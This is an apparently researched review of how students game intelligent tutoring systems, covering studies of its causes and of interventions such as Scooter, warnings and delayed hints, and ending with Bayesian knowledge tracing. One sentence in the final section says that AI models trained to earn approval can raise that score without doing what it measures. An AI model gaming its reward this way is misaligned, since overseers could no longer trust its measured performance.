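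The sample also contains only 35% of the students in the larger group who had enrolled in college, because the others had no usable LinkedIn record or had not yet graduated. Some had been out of college for only about five months. A student who gamed heavily in middle school but still finished college probably had other advantages, such as strong support at home, so studying only college students could make gaming look less harmful than it was.

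The gaming scores here are also about four times as high as those of the college-goers in the 2013 study, which is odd because both papers describe the same detector and platform in the same years. The scores may still rank students sensibly within each study, but they can't be taken as the share of time a student spent gaming.

*Long-Term Prediction from Topic-Level Knowledge and Engagement in Mathematics Learning* (Zambrano and Baker, 2024) examined students' knowledge in finer detail and found that mastering functions was the most important predictor of both college enrolment and a STEM career. Knowledge mattered most for predicting enrolment in general, while confusion and concentration became more important for predicting STEM careers. Baker is an author of all three long-run studies, so they do not independently confirm one another.

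### Why a predictor need not be a cause

Suppose a school has 100 students who know little mathematics and 100 who know a lot. In the first group, 40 students game and 40% of the group go to college. In the second, 10 game and 70% go to college. Suppose gaming has no effect on anyone's chances of going to college. The 50 gamers will then include 23 college students (46%), and the 150 others will include 87 (58%). A researcher who compared gamers with non-gamers would find a 12-point gap, which would disappear in a comparison of students with the same knowledge.

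The long-run results look much like this kind of confounding, but they would look the same if gaming did harm by reducing knowledge. Some of the 100 weak students would then be weak because they had gamed, and comparing them only with other weak students would hide the harm. Almeda and Baker make this point and say they can't distinguish between the two explanations from their findings.

Both studies estimated knowledge and gaming from the same period of logs. The knowledge estimate depends on students' first responses, which gaming distorts, so it partly measures gaming. Controlling for it may therefore remove some of the effect the researchers wanted to find. A test taken before students used the tutor would have been a better control, because gaming in the tutor could not have affected it.

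Motivation is even harder to rule out as an explanation. A student who has no interest in mathematics may game the tutor at 13, avoid mathematics courses at 16 and choose another career at 22. Stopping the gaming would then change none of the later choices. Almeda and Baker accept that gaming may be a side effect of low motivation. Detectors of boredom and concentration measure how a student seems to feel during a lesson, which is a poor measure of what the student wants to do in life.

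Neither study's regressions included family income or the student's district. The urban district had more poor families and low test scores, so if its students also gamed more, part of the link between gaming and college could reflect differences between districts.

The evidence about learning within a lesson deserves more weight than the evidence about later education, because less time passes between the gaming and the outcome. Rushing past the material seems likely to make students learn less, though probably not on every fast click. The case that gaming itself keeps students out of college or science is much weaker. A teacher can still use heavy gaming as an early sign that a student needs attention, even if gaming doesn't cause the later outcomes. To find out whether reducing gaming would help, researchers have to reduce it for some students and compare them with others.

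## Why students game: questionnaires, think-alouds and comparisons of lessons

In the same class, some students game heavily and others hardly at all. A student may game because they dislike mathematics or give up easily. The lesson may also be the cause, if its hints are so hard to follow that even a willing student stops reading them. Or gaming may make sense at the time to a student whose goal is to get past the problem. All of these could be true of one student, but they suggest different remedies. For example, rewriting the hints won't help much if the student would have skipped any hint.

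### A popular guess that failed

Researchers first suspected that some students game because they have performance goals, meaning they care more about doing well, or appearing to, than about learning. *Do Performance Goals Lead Students to Game the System?* (Baker, Roll and colleagues, 2005) tested this on 102 middle-school students who used the scatterplot lesson. The students answered two multiple-choice questions about their goals. One asked which kind of problem they would like best. Three of the four answers described problems that were easy or would show how smart the student was, and the fourth described problems the student would learn a lot from. The researchers measured gaming with their detector of harmful gaming.

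The correlation between performance goals and harmful gaming was 0.00. Students who chose performance answers to both questions worked more carefully than the others, with a median response time of 4.9 seconds against 4.4 and fewer errors. They completed about as many steps and learned about as much. Baker and colleagues suggested that these students may have wanted to do well from minute to minute and keep their skill bars rising, which would be a reason not to guess.

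Anxiety, another popular explanation, was also almost uncorrelated with harmful gaming (−0.04 for anxiety about the tutor and −0.02 for anxiety about computers in general). But students who gamed harmfully did like computers and the tutor slightly less (both correlations were about −0.2). The researchers suggested three possible reasons. These students might believe that a computer can't give useful help, they might not bother because the computer doesn't care whether they learn, or they might be using gaming to refuse work without the teacher noticing.

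### Thirteen hypotheses

*Why Students Engage in “Gaming the System” Behavior in Interactive Learning Environments* (Baker, Walonoski and colleagues, 2008) combined the 2005 study with two more questionnaire studies, one of 108 Cognitive Tutor students and one of 323 ASSISTments students. Together the three studies covered 13 hypotheses. The table gives some of the correlations between students' answers and how much gaming a detector found in their logs.

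| What the student agreed with or reported | Students in study | Correlation with gaming | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being good at mathematics | 323 | −0.26 | <0.001 |
| Trying to finish whatever they begin | 108 | −0.26 | 0.01 |
| Finding many problems frustratingly hard | 323 | 0.23 | <0.001 |
| Liking mathematics class | 323 | −0.21 | <0.001 |
| Liking computers | 102 | −0.20 | 0.04 |
| Finding mathematics boring | 108 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
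| Believing that hard work brings success in mathematics | 323 | −0.12 | 0.04 |
| Aiming to get through as many problems as possible | 323 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Fearing to do poorly on a new problem | 102 | −0.04 | 0.71 |

The new studies gave little support to two of the three explanations for dislike of the tutor. Students who gamed were not significantly more likely to think that the tutor ignored their feelings, or to have habits of quiet refusal such as forgetting tasks they didn't want to do. The evidence was slightly better for the third explanation, doubts about the tutor's help, which correlated with gaming at 0.19 in one study (p = 0.07). In the ASSISTments study, gamers were a little more likely to say that being told the answer helped more than reading hints (a correlation of 0.12), but no less likely to say that the hints had helped them. Neither wanting more control nor thinking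 mathematics unimportant predicted gaming.

Even the clearest links are small. If frustration and gaming have a correlation of 0.23, about 57% of the more frustrated half of a class will be in the half that games more, compared with 43% of the less frustrated half. A teacher who used this questionnaire to identify gamers would do only slightly better than chance.

The result for the item closest to helplessness, the belief that effort is pointless, is weaker still. Students who gamed were slightly less likely to believe that hard work would bring success, but they were not significantly more likely to think that some people are just good at mathematics. The ASSISTments questionnaire had 23 closed questions, so about one would pass the 5% test by chance even if none were related to gaming. The three results with p-values below 0.001 are too strong to explain this way, but the result about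 hard work could be chance.

The correlation of −0.26 between gaming and students' belief that they are good at mathematics may add nothing about attitudes, though Baker and colleagues count it as evidence that gamers dislike the subject. Students can know they are bad at mathematics without disliking it, and earlier studies had already found that students with little knowledge game more. The correlation of −0.21 between gaming and liking the class is better evidence of dislike, though weak students probably like the class less too.

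The link with frustration has a similar problem. The questionnaire item combined frustration with difficulty, and the researchers measured gaming in ASSISTments with hand-written rules for hint abuse and repeated guessing. If those rules ignored timing, as the ASSISTments rule described earlier did, students who were really stuck would have been frustrated and also counted as gaming. The students also filled in the questionnaire at the end of the year, so some may have found the problems hard because they had gamed earlier ones.

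The researchers also asked 18 teachers to choose the three main reasons for gaming. Twelve chose frustration, 11 chose a lack of drive and 9 chose performance goals. They were partly right, at least about frustration. Nobody chose dislike of the software, but a creator of ASSISTments had handed out the survey, so some teachers may have avoided that answer out of politeness. Several said that many of their students also game on days when they don't use computers, which suggests that the software isn't the only cause.

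### Motivation after allowing for the lesson

Motivation may matter more than these weak correlations suggest if students work on different lessons. A keen student may game less than is normal for a lesson where gaming is common, yet still game more than a bored student in a lesson where gaming is rare.

According to Huang and colleagues, Dang and Koedinger found in 2019 that each student's simple average of detected gaming was unrelated to all but one measure of motivation. When Dang and Koedinger controlled for the section of the curriculum, each student's estimated tendency to game was strongly associated with a range of motivational measures. Students had answered the motivation questions when they started using the system, so gaming in it could not have affected their answers. In their own data, Huang and colleagues also found a link between adjusted gaming and how competent students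 felt in mathematics.

Lesson differences may therefore have hidden part of the effect of motivation in the 2008 ASSISTments study, which used a whole year's problems. They can't explain the weak links in the 2005 study, because all of its students used the same scatterplot lesson. Controlling for the section also removes some of the detector's errors, as the menu problems in the algebra tutor showed, so the 2019 result may come partly from a better measure of gaming as well as a better comparison between students.

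### Lessons with more gaming

In 2007, Baker tried to predict how much a student would game in a lesson, knowing only which lesson it was or only who the student was. *How Content and Interface Features Influence Student Choices Within the Learning Spaces*, by Baker, Corbett and colleagues, reports the results for two tutors. In a middle-school tutor, the lesson explained 55% of the variance in gaming and the student explained 16%. In an algebra tutor, each explained 18%.

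Baker interpreted the algebra result as favoring the lesson too, because the model used 21 parameters for lessons and 58 for students, and extra parameters help a model fit chance variation. That argument is fair, but the algebra result favors the lesson by a far narrower margin than 55% to 16%. Gaming rates also varied a great deal between lessons. According to Huang and colleagues, the average gaming rate was above 20% in 31% of the lessons in the 2007 study, and three lessons reached 40%.

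A 2009 study by Baker's group tried to find out why students game some lessons more than others. Six people, including three tutor designers and a mathematics teacher, listed 79 ways lessons can differ. These included difficulty, the quality of hints, the layout of the screen and whether a problem mentioned something like being a rock star. The researchers scored 22 algebra lessons on these features and ran a gaming detector over about 1.2 million logged actions.

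They then used principal component analysis, which groups features that tend to occur together, to reduce the 79 features to six factors. Only one factor correlated significantly with gaming, and it explained 29% of the variance. Gaming was more common in lessons with these features:

- The same number stood for two different things in a problem.
- More of the hints referred to abstract principles.
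- Reading hints did little to improve students' later performance.
- The meaning of the toolbar icons was not obvious.
- Hints asked the student to perform some action.
- Hints gave no direction such as "try a larger number".
- Problems contained no extra text to make them more interesting.

The researchers dismissed an eighth feature, the absence of a rare software flaw, as an accident of one unusual lesson. They then added two features from outside the factor. Gaming was more common when it was unclear where to start a problem, and less common in lessons on solving equations. Together, the factor and these two features explained 56% of the variance.

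Most of these results make sense. A student stuck on 65 = 10x + __ may get nothing from a hint about the distributive property and, after a second hint of the same kind, has little reason to read a third. Clicking through the hints to the answer is then the easiest way to find out what to enter. The result for equation lessons is harder to explain. These lessons contain no story text, so they should have had more gaming if interesting text were what mattered.

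But with 79 features and only 22 lessons, some features will match the gaming rates by chance. Three features individually correlated with gaming at the 5% level. If the researchers tested all 79 separately, as they seem to have done, they should have expected about four such correlations even if none of the features mattered. The best single feature, whether a lesson was about solving equations, explained 30% of the variance. The best of 79 unrelated, random features would do at least that well about half the time. The features are better read as ideas to test than as established causes. LearnLab's *Closing the Loop* describes a later project that proposed to use them as design principles for new lessons.

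The 56% is also a share of the variance between lessons' average gaming rates, and averaging over students removes most of the differences between students. Zhang and colleagues describe it as more than five times the variance that student traits explain, but the figure for traits comes from studies that predicted individual students' gaming. If the 2009 study used much the same algebra logs as Baker's 2007 study, lessons accounted for 18% of the variance in individual students' gaming, and the features accounted for 56% of that, or about 10%. This is less than the 18% that Baker could explain by knowing who the student was.

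### Why another study favoured the student

Muldner and colleagues concluded the opposite in *An analysis of students' gaming behaviors in an intelligent tutoring system* (2011), finding that gaming depended more on the student than on the problem. They studied six college physics classes that used a tutor called Andes for homework and test preparation. Huang and colleagues report that the student explained 50% of the variance in gaming, the problem 19%, and the two together 61%. When Muldner and colleagues randomly split the data into two parts, gaming rates were also more consistent between the parts for students than for problems.

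Baker compared lessons and Muldner and colleagues compared problems, but that doesn't seem to explain their different results. Each problem belongs to a lesson, so the problem should predict gaming at least as well as the lesson does. Data on single problems are noisier, because a student takes only a few actions on each, but noise would also lower the share of variation in gaming explained by the student.

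The variety in each sample probably matters more, because the percentage of variance that students or lessons explain depends on how much they differ in the data. The Cognitive Tutor lessons had different screens and controls, while the Andes problems may have been more alike, which would leave less variance for the problem to explain. The settings also differed. Pupils in a classroom work at the same time under the same teacher, but college students doing homework can each settle into their own habits, with nobody there to stop a student who always rushes.

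The gaming detectors also differed. Muldner and colleagues built their own for Andes, and Baker used one trained to find harmful gaming. A detector that raises more false alarms on some kinds of exercise than on others will exaggerate the importance of the lesson, and one that mistakes fast typing for gaming will exaggerate the importance of the student.

The difference between college physics and school mathematics can't be the whole explanation, because Muldner and colleagues also checked their result on high-school students using the Algebra Cognitive Tutor and again found that the student was the better predictor. But the disagreement over algebra was always small, since Baker had found 18% for both students and lessons. The large advantage for lessons comes from the middle-school tutor, and the 50% for students comes from Andes. Both students and lessons probably matter, with a balance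 that probably depends on the system. Botelho and colleagues reached the same conclusion in 2021, according to Huang and colleagues. A school therefore can't assume that either percentage applies to its own software.

### Gaming as a plan to finish

Students may also game because it serves their purpose at the moment. In what psychologists call self-regulated learning, students work out what a task requires, make a plan, carry it out and change course when it fails. A student with five minutes left and three problems to finish may do all of this well, but with the aim of finishing rather than learning. This is why gaming has been called "self-regulated non-learning".

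Zhang and colleagues looked for evidence of such thinking in recordings from 2023 of nine undergraduates and one graduate student thinking aloud as they used a tutoring system for stoichiometry, the arithmetic of quantities in chemistry. A researcher prompted anyone who fell silent for more than five seconds. Each student received a $15 gift card. The students rated their prior knowledge of the topic at 3.4 out of 5 on average.

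The recordings contained 401 utterances, each covering everything a student said between one action and the next. Two coders marked four activities in them: processing information (such as reading a hint aloud), planning, enacting (describing an action just taken or about to be taken) and realising that something was wrong. The researchers also divided the logs into 117 clips and labelled 39 of them (33%) as gaming.

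| | 78 ordinary clips | 39 gaming clips |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of words spoken | 74 | 105 |
| Clips with processing information | 24% | 46% |
| Clips with planning | 27% | 21% |
| Clips with enacting | 51% | 46% |
| Clips with realising an error | 19% | 26% |

In gaming clips, students also went from planning to enacting less often than in ordinary clips, and tended to go straight from processing information to enacting. One student read out a hint that contained a molecular weight, wondered what it meant and just entered the number. Zhang and colleagues conclude that students who game are still thinking, but react to the tutor's messages instead of planning ahead.

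The extra words are weaker evidence of thought than they look. Gaming clips averaged 42% more words than other clips, but only 18% more after adjusting for how much each student usually talked, so the talkative students must have done more of the gaming. The statistical model also allowed for much less variation in word counts between clips than is usual, which makes the result look more certain than it is. And coders often recognise gaming by hint requests and errors, so gaming clips are likely to contain more mistakes to complain about and more hints to read aloud, which students can do without thinking about them.

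The findings on planning and errors depend on very few clips. If students had planned as often in the 39 gaming clips as in the others, about 10 or 11 would have contained planning, and 8 did. For errors, the expected number was 7 or 8 and the actual number was 10.

The published 95% intervals for the odds ratios run from 0.54 to 0.55 for planning and from 1.42 to 1.43 for errors. These are too narrow to be believable with so little data, and something probably went wrong when the researchers fitted the models. A simple calculation from the clip counts gives intervals of about 0.3 to 1.8 for planning and 0.6 to 3.6 for errors, so either difference could easily be chance. The evidence for an increase in processing information is stronger, with a published interval of 1.20 to 9.96.

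These students may also have behaved differently from pupils in class. At an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute, 105 words take about 42 seconds to say, or about five seconds for each of the eight actions in a clip. That pace is much slower than three hint requests in three seconds. Thinking aloud may have slowed the students down, or the coders may have counted some fairly thoughtful trial and error as gaming.

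Ten students are enough to show that a person may game while reading the hints and noticing mistakes, so gaming doesn't always mean that a student has stopped paying attention. They can't show how common this is, especially among 13-year-olds who get no gift card and have a year of lessons to complete. We also learn little about motives from the study, because the coders recorded only what the students did.

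The questionnaires don't give the strategy explanation much support either. If students game to finish, those who say they want to get through as many problems as possible should game more, but in the ASSISTments study the correlation was only 0.10. This doesn't rule the explanation out, because a goal that lasts five minutes might not appear in a questionnaire about the whole year. Zhang and colleagues recommend that tutors help students plan and monitor their own work, instead of only blocking or punishing gaming. This may be good advice, but a difference of two or three clips is weak evidence that gamers plan less.

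## Experiments that try to reduce gaming

Students who stop gaming don't necessarily learn more. They may copy from a neighbour instead, or something other than gaming may have been holding them back. A trial therefore has to measure gaming and learning separately, and several published trials measured only one.

### An animated dog that disapproved

In 2006, Baker's group published a trial of Scooter the Tutor, an animated dog on screen during the scatterplot lesson. Scooter looked happy and occasionally gave an encouraging message while a student worked normally. When a detector of harmful gaming flagged the student, Scooter looked increasingly displeased. A student who still got the answer by gaming received extra exercises on the skipped material, such as a question about a concept behind the step. If the student tried to game those too, Scooter looked angry.

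The trial took place in five classes at two schools near Pittsburgh. One group of 51 students used the lesson with Scooter, and another 51 used it without. The groups did this in different weeks, for 80 minutes each. The researchers used classroom observers to measure gaming because the detector controlled Scooter, so measuring with the detector could have biased the results.

The observers saw 18% of students gaming the tutor in the lesson with Scooter, compared with 33% in the ordinary lesson (about 9 students against 17). The difference fell just short of statistical significance. Gaming took up about 2.5% of class time with Scooter and nearly 6% without it, because fewer students gamed and those who did spent slightly less of their time on it (14% against 17%).

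Students did not game less after Scooter had shown anger or given them exercises. The researchers suggested that Scooter's presence alone may have discouraged some students from gaming. The whole group had also heard in advance how Scooter would react, so some may have decided at the start that gaming wasn't worth the trouble.

The two groups learned about the same amount. But in the Scooter group, the third of students who received the most extra exercises started behind the others and caught up by the post-test. In the other group, the half who gamed most harmfully started behind and fell further back. Learning was unrelated to how often Scooter showed anger at a student, so if anything helped, it was probably the exercises.

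The result is encouraging, but nobody assigned the exercises at random. Students with low first scores have more room to improve, and some of them were just unlucky on the first test, which could explain the gains. That explanation is less likely because weak students in the other group had the same room to improve and didn't. Still, comparing a third of one group with half of another can't establish that the exercises caused the improvement.

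Later accounts describe the trial more favorably. *Effect of Gamification on Gamers*, by Vanacore, Gurung and colleagues, says that Scooter significantly reduced gaming and improved learning compared with a control group. The claim about gaming is a little too strong, and the claim about learning isn't true of the groups as a whole. Students who received Scooter's responses also generally disliked the dog.

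### Warnings and progress graphs

A gentler approach is to show students what they are doing. Walonoski and Heffernan (2006), in *Prevention of Off-Task Gaming Behavior in Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, added two pop-up warnings and a graph to ASSISTments. One warning appeared after three wrong answers in a row on at least three steps, and the other after bottom-out hints on at least three steps. Like their hand-written gaming rule, the warnings did not depend on speed.

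The graph was a timeline of everything the student had done, with green for right answers, yellow for hints and red for errors and bottom-out hints. It stayed on the screen, where a passing teacher could see it. Walonoski and Heffernan hoped students who might be watched at any moment would correct themselves. They also thought a graph would be harder to exploit than a warning, since it didn't change how the tutor worked.

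Students mostly ignored the warnings about hints. In 88% of 1,664 cases, the student next asked for another hint. After the warnings about guessing, students next entered another answer in 92% of 2,262 cases, and 55% of those answers were wrong. Walonoski and Heffernan concluded that students were ignoring these warnings too, but a student who took the warning seriously and stopped to think would also have entered an answer next. Their analysis counted students' next actions but did not include how long students took before acting.

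To test the whole package, the researchers switched it off for students who had been using it and on for students who hadn't. The table gives each group's average gaming score per day, calculated with the same rules that triggered the warnings.

| Group | Students | Before the switch | After the switch | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings and graph on, then off | 70 | 3.62 | 0.80 | 78% |
| Warnings and graph off, then on | 57 | 6.24 | 1.78 | 71% |

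Gaming fell sharply in both groups. Walonoski and Heffernan pointed out that it fell by more points in the group that gained the warnings and graph (p = 0.08), and suggested that the other group had already learned not to game. But the first group had started with a much higher gaming score, and in percentage terms gaming fell slightly more in the group that lost the warnings and graph.

The score for guessing also dropped by about 99% in both groups. Since this happened whether the package was turned on or off, something else was probably responsible. Most students used the tutor only once after the switch, for about half an hour, which gave them less time to build up a score. So the experiment is poor evidence that the package reduced gaming, and it didn't measure learning.

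Nine of the ten teachers who answered a survey agreed that the graph would help them assess their students, and this may be its best use. A long red streak could mean guessing or confusion, and a teacher can go over and find out which. According to Vanacore and colleagues, in 2020 Xia and colleagues also reduced gaming with graphs of students' behaviour, again without measuring the effect on learning.

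Ivon Arroyo and colleagues did measure learning in a 2007 trial with a geometry tutor. Between problems, students saw a simple display of their progress with suggestions and encouragement. They learned more and came to like the tutor and mathematics better. This may be partly because the messages never interrupted a problem, whereas Scooter stepped in as soon as a student gamed a step.

The effect on gaming is less clear. LearnLab lists the 2007 trial among those that reduced gaming, but Arroyo told other researchers that students had only shifted from one kind of gaming to another. If so, the messages must have improved learning in some way other than by reducing gaming.

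### Teaching students to ask for help well

Tutors can also teach students when to ask for a hint and how to use it. In *Improving students' help-seeking skills using metacognitive feedback in an intelligent tutoring system*, Roll, Aleven and colleagues (2011) tested the Help Tutor, an addition to the geometry tutor. It gave students immediate feedback on mistakes in how they used help, as well as the usual feedback on their geometry.

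In a study of 58 students, the Help Tutor improved how students sought help. A second study, of 67 students, added lessons on help-seeking and practice in judging one's own ability. Help-seeking improved again, and students kept up the better habits on new material over the following month, after the researchers had switched the support off. Few trials on gaming have followed students for that long after the treatment ended. The result suggests that students can keep behaving well without the software correcting them.

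The students didn't learn more geometry, though. The same group had reported in 2007 that this kind of combined support taught students more about how to seek help well, but improved neither their geometry nor their use of help on paper. With 67 students, a small gain could have gone unnoticed. The advice may also have been partly wrong, since the 2014 study of the geometry tutor found that students with little skill on a step gained more from trying it than from asking for help.

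### Slower hints and hints that nobody requested

A simpler approach is to slow gaming down. MATHia makes students wait a few seconds between hints, and by 2005 the Cognitive Tutors in hundreds of schools delayed the bottom-out hint. Murray and VanLehn (2005) wrote in *Effects of Dissuading Unnecessary Help Requests While Providing Proactive Help* that they knew of no research that had tested whether such delays work.

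They tested a stronger version in a calculus tutor. They randomly chose 27 students to receive hints only after 10 seconds, told them to expect a "substantial delay", and asked them not to request help unless they really needed it. The other 33 students got hints immediately and no instructions about asking for help. In both groups, the tutor also offered unrequested hints at about half of the points where it could.

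Students in the delayed group asked for help 7.4 times on average, compared with 22.8 times in the other group. The treatment discouraged requests, but some of those it prevented may have been sensible. The trial also can't separate the effect of the delay from the effect of being asked to hold back.

The groups did not differ significantly in how much they learned. Among the 28 students with the lowest pre-test scores, those in the delayed group gained 4.9 points out of 28 and the others gained 1.8. The p-value was 0.10, and Murray and VanLehn looked at this subgroup after finding no effect overall, so the difference justifies little more than a larger trial.

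Students who asked for more help also scored lower on the post-test, even after allowing for the pre-test. If the requests themselves caused the lower scores, the treatment should have raised the delayed group's scores by about 0.3 standard deviations, judging from the published figures. A trial with 60 students could easily miss an effect of that size, so the result neither supports nor rules out harm from asking too often.

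The logic tutor Deep Thought takes almost the opposite approach and offers help before students ask. In *Extending the Hint Factory for the assistance dilemma* (Maniktala, Isvik and colleagues, 2020), a model predicted at the start of each step whether a student was about to waste effort. If so, the tutor showed a statement worth proving next. The student still had to find the rule and the earlier statements that prove it, so they couldn't finish the step just by reading the hint.

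The trial took place in a university mathematics course, where 66 students with these hints and 45 without completed the homework. Students with the hints received 28 on average and requested another 6, while the others requested 14. Those with the hints also worked on a step for longer before asking, with a median of 44 seconds compared with 21.

Maniktala and colleagues also report that students given automatic hints made an average of 6 hint requests in under 17 seconds, compared with 15 for students without them. But the students without automatic hints averaged only 14 requests of any speed, so these figures can't all be right. A student who has just received a hint also has less reason to request one, so the drop may not mean that students had become more patient.

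On a harder set of problems without hints, students from the hint group took 18 minutes, compared with 29 for the other students, and their proofs tended to be shorter. The evidence is strong for time but weaker for proof length, where the p-value of 0.04 appears to come from a one-sided test (a two-sided test would give about 0.08). These results are still better evidence of learning than most trials on gaming have produced, but the trial wasn't designed to reduce gaming and can't show that less gaming caused the improvement.

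The timing of hints seems to matter. In earlier terms, when the same tutor gave hints at random points, students who received more of them took longer on the final problems. In *Unproductive Help-seeking in Programming*, Marwan, Dombe and Price (2020) piloted another new way of displaying hints, which more than halved the chance that students would use help unproductively, with some signs of better learning.

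### Turning algebra into a game

Another idea is to redesign the activity so that students no longer want to skip it. According to Vanacore and colleagues, Richey and colleagues (2021) compared a mathematics game with ordinary software covering the same content. The game had characters who gave feedback and a story that explained why the student was solving each problem. Students who played the game gamed the system less and learned more.

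Richey and colleagues used mediation analysis, which tests whether one measured difference can account for another. After they controlled for how much students gamed, the game's advantage on the post-test disappeared. This is the most direct evidence so far that reducing gaming improves learning, but the experiment varied the software rather than gaming directly. The game might also have made students care more, leading them both to game less and to learn more. A detector may also flag honest work more often in one version than in the other, as happened with the menu problems in the algebra tutor.

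Vanacore and colleagues asked a different question, whether students who would game ordinary software do better with something else. They used a trial of 1,976 seventh-grade students in ten schools in the south-eastern United States, which took place during the COVID-19 pandemic. Within each class, students went at random into one of four groups for nine weekly half-hour sessions:

- Ordinary ASSISTments problems, with immediate feedback and hints that ended in the answer (402 students).
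- The same problems with one attempt each, and no feedback or hints until the end of the problem set (385 students).
- *DragonBox*, a game in which students free a dragon by isolating its box, which amounts to solving for x. Numbers and algebraic symbols appear only gradually (372 students).
- *From Here to There!*, a game in which students drag symbols around to turn one expression into another that is equal to it (817 students).

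### Estimating who would have gamed

The researchers could observe gaming only in the first group. A student in the *DragonBox* group might have guessed constantly in ordinary ASSISTments if assigned to it. Vanacore and colleagues therefore treated the tendency to game ordinary ASSISTments as something each student had before the trial began, and estimated it for everyone.

The researchers cut the first group's logs into 89,960 clips of 20 seconds and ran the expert's 13 patterns on them, which flagged 4.6% of the clips. They then used a statistical model to relate these flags to what they knew about each student beforehand, including state test scores, mathematics anxiety and time spent on the pre-test. The model also allowed for differences between problems, teachers and schools. For example, students who had low state test scores or rushed the pre-test gamed more.

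For the other 1,574 students, the model estimated a tendency from the same information. If a student in the *DragonBox* group had a low state test score and hurried through the pre-test, the model would give this student a tendency like that of similar students in the first group, plus a random amount, because similar students don't all game equally. It repeated this thousands of times to account for the uncertainty. The method works because random assignment put the same kinds of students in every group.

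Finally, the model estimated how the effect of each version on post-test scores changed with the tendency to game:

effect = β₁ + β₃ × tendency

An average student has a tendency of 0, so β₁ is the effect on that student. A student with a tendency of 1 has about 2.7 times the usual odds of a flag, and only about 5% of students were above that level. If β₃ is positive, the version works better for gamers than for other students.

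The table shows the effects derived from the published estimates, in standard deviations of the post-test. Each effect is relative to ordinary ASSISTments for the same kind of student.

| Version | Tendency of −1 (games little) | Tendency of 0 (average) | Tendency of 1 (games a lot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed hints and feedback | −0.20 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| *From Here to There!* | 0.09 | 0.01 | −0.07 |
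| *DragonBox* | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

The average student probably learned less when hints and feedback came late. The estimated effect was also negative for most students who game a little more than average, and it was zero for a student who games a lot. Vanacore and colleagues say that delays may help gamers, but this applies only to the few students with an even higher tendency to game.

*From Here to There!* may have harmed students prone to gaming. The researchers suspect that its goals were too abstract and frustrated these students further, which would fit the earlier finding that students gamed more in lessons with abstract hints. *DragonBox* seems to have helped most students, whatever their tendency to game. Both games give feedback on performance and let students replay problems, so turning a lesson into a game is not enough by itself to help students who game.

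All the results for heavy gamers are uncertain. For a gaming tendency of 1, a rough 95% interval runs from −0.17 to 0.17 for delayed help and from −0.21 to 0.07 for *From Here to There!*. Under the model, there is a 90% chance that delayed help suits gamers better than other learners, and a 91% chance that *From Here to There!* suits them worse.

The 13 patterns also missed students who abuse hints without answering wrong, because each pattern, as Vanacore and colleagues list them, includes at least one wrong answer. The invented student who clicked through three hints and correctly copied the 60 would not match any of them. The trial therefore estimated mainly who would guess, and students who only abuse hints may respond differently when hints disappear.

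### New tricks and lost help

When a tutor blocks one way of gaming, students may switch to another, which researchers call displacement. In the invented logs, the student who abused hints finished the step in 6 seconds, and the one who guessed took 10. If the tutor made students wait 10 seconds for each hint, reaching the third hint would take at least 30 seconds, and guessing would be faster. If students then switched to guessing, hint requests would fall, and researchers who counted only those requests would mistake the switch for a drop in gaming.

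Murray and VanLehn saw another kind of displacement. Their tutor sometimes offered help when a student selected a step, so a few students repeatedly selected and cancelled a step until a hint appeared. LearnLab cites the study as evidence that students find new strategies when gaming is made harder. That may well be true, but Murray and VanLehn mention only "a few instances", without a count, so we can't tell from the study how much of the old behaviour the new strategy replaced.

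Deep Thought's students had a similar opportunity, because a run of poor steps could trigger a hint. They took fewer quick, unproductive steps than the students without automatic hints, so there was no sign that they were taking poor steps on purpose. They had less to gain from doing so, because the rules that triggered the hints were complicated and the hints left some work to do. But the hints also steered students towards good steps, which could have hidden a few deliberately poor ones.

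Preventing gaming can also hurt students who weren't gaming. In the ASSISTments trial, withholding hints and feedback until the end made hint abuse and repeated guessing impossible, but the average student probably learned less. Students could still type anything and move on.

Vanacore and colleagues suggest withholding immediate help from students only while they are gaming. This would spare honest students if the detector made few mistakes, but no published detector is that accurate. Withholding help would also give students who game a good reason to find out what triggers the detector.

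### Learning to fool the detector

Baker and colleagues warned in 2005 that a student who loses something whenever the detector flags gaming can avoid the loss by learning properly, or by gaming in a way that the detector misses. They argued that a tutor should therefore respond in a way that makes proper use of the software "in the student's interest".

The second option can be very easy. In the version of the 13 patterns that Vanacore and colleagues used, a student who spends three seconds or less on each hint counts as searching for the last one, while a student who spends four to eight seconds counts as scanning the messages. A student who waited four seconds before each click would no longer count as searching. The student wouldn't need to know the rule, only to notice that the warnings stop after a short wait. The log would show more patient behaviour although the student still hadn't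 read the hints.

Scooter's extra exercises partly fit the advice from 2005, because they took back the time students saved by gaming and gave them another chance to learn. But they also gave students who disliked extra work a reason to avoid detection. The researchers were right to use human observers, since the detector's count could have fallen either because students gamed less or because they hid it better.

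None of these trials measured whether students learned to fool a detector, and Scooter's 80 minutes were too short to test this. Researchers would have to run a detector for months and have it trigger a response that students care about in some classes but not in others. Throughout, people would label samples of the logs from both groups of classes without knowing which class a sample came from. If the detector missed more and more gaming only in the classes where it triggered a response, students were probably learning to avoid detection.

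Redesigning the lesson avoids the problem, because there is no detector for students to fool. LearnLab describes a trial planned for 2010 and 2011 with an algebra lesson on systems of equations that students gamed heavily. One new version would have fewer abstract hints and a giant arrow showing where to go next, and another would also have more interesting problem texts. Observers would record gaming, and tests would measure learning. The project page gives no results.

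## What happens when mastery, time, points or approval is the target

A tutoring system moves a learner on when its estimate of the learner's mastery passes a threshold, so the estimate is a target for the learner as well as a measurement. Schools and companies set other targets, such as lessons completed or how much employees use a tool, and AI developers train models to earn approval. People and models can raise all these numbers without doing what the numbers are supposed to measure. How easily they can do this depends mostly on what earns credit.

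### How a tutor updates its mastery estimate

MATHia uses a version of Bayesian knowledge tracing, a method that Corbett and Anderson set out in *Knowledge tracing* (1994). It needs four probabilities for each skill:

- Start (L): the student already knows the skill.
- Slip (S): a student who knows the skill gets the step wrong anyway.
- Guess (G): a student who doesn't know the skill gets the step right anyway.
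- Learning (T): a student who doesn't know the skill learns it from one step.

After the first attempt at a step, the tutor works out how likely it is that the student already knew the skill:

after a right answer: P = L(1 − S) / [L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G]

after an error: P = LS / [LS + (1 − L)(1 − G)]

It then adds the chance that the student has just learned the skill, and the result becomes the L for the next step:

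new L = P + (1 − P)T

Suppose the values for multiplying out a bracket are L = 0.30, S = 0.10, G = 0.20 and T = 0.15. If the student's first attempt is right, P is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14), or about 0.66, and the learning term raises the estimate to 0.71. A second right answer raises it to 0.93 and a third to 0.99, above MATHia's threshold of 0.95. If the first attempt is wrong, P is 0.05, and the learning term raises the estimate to 0.19.

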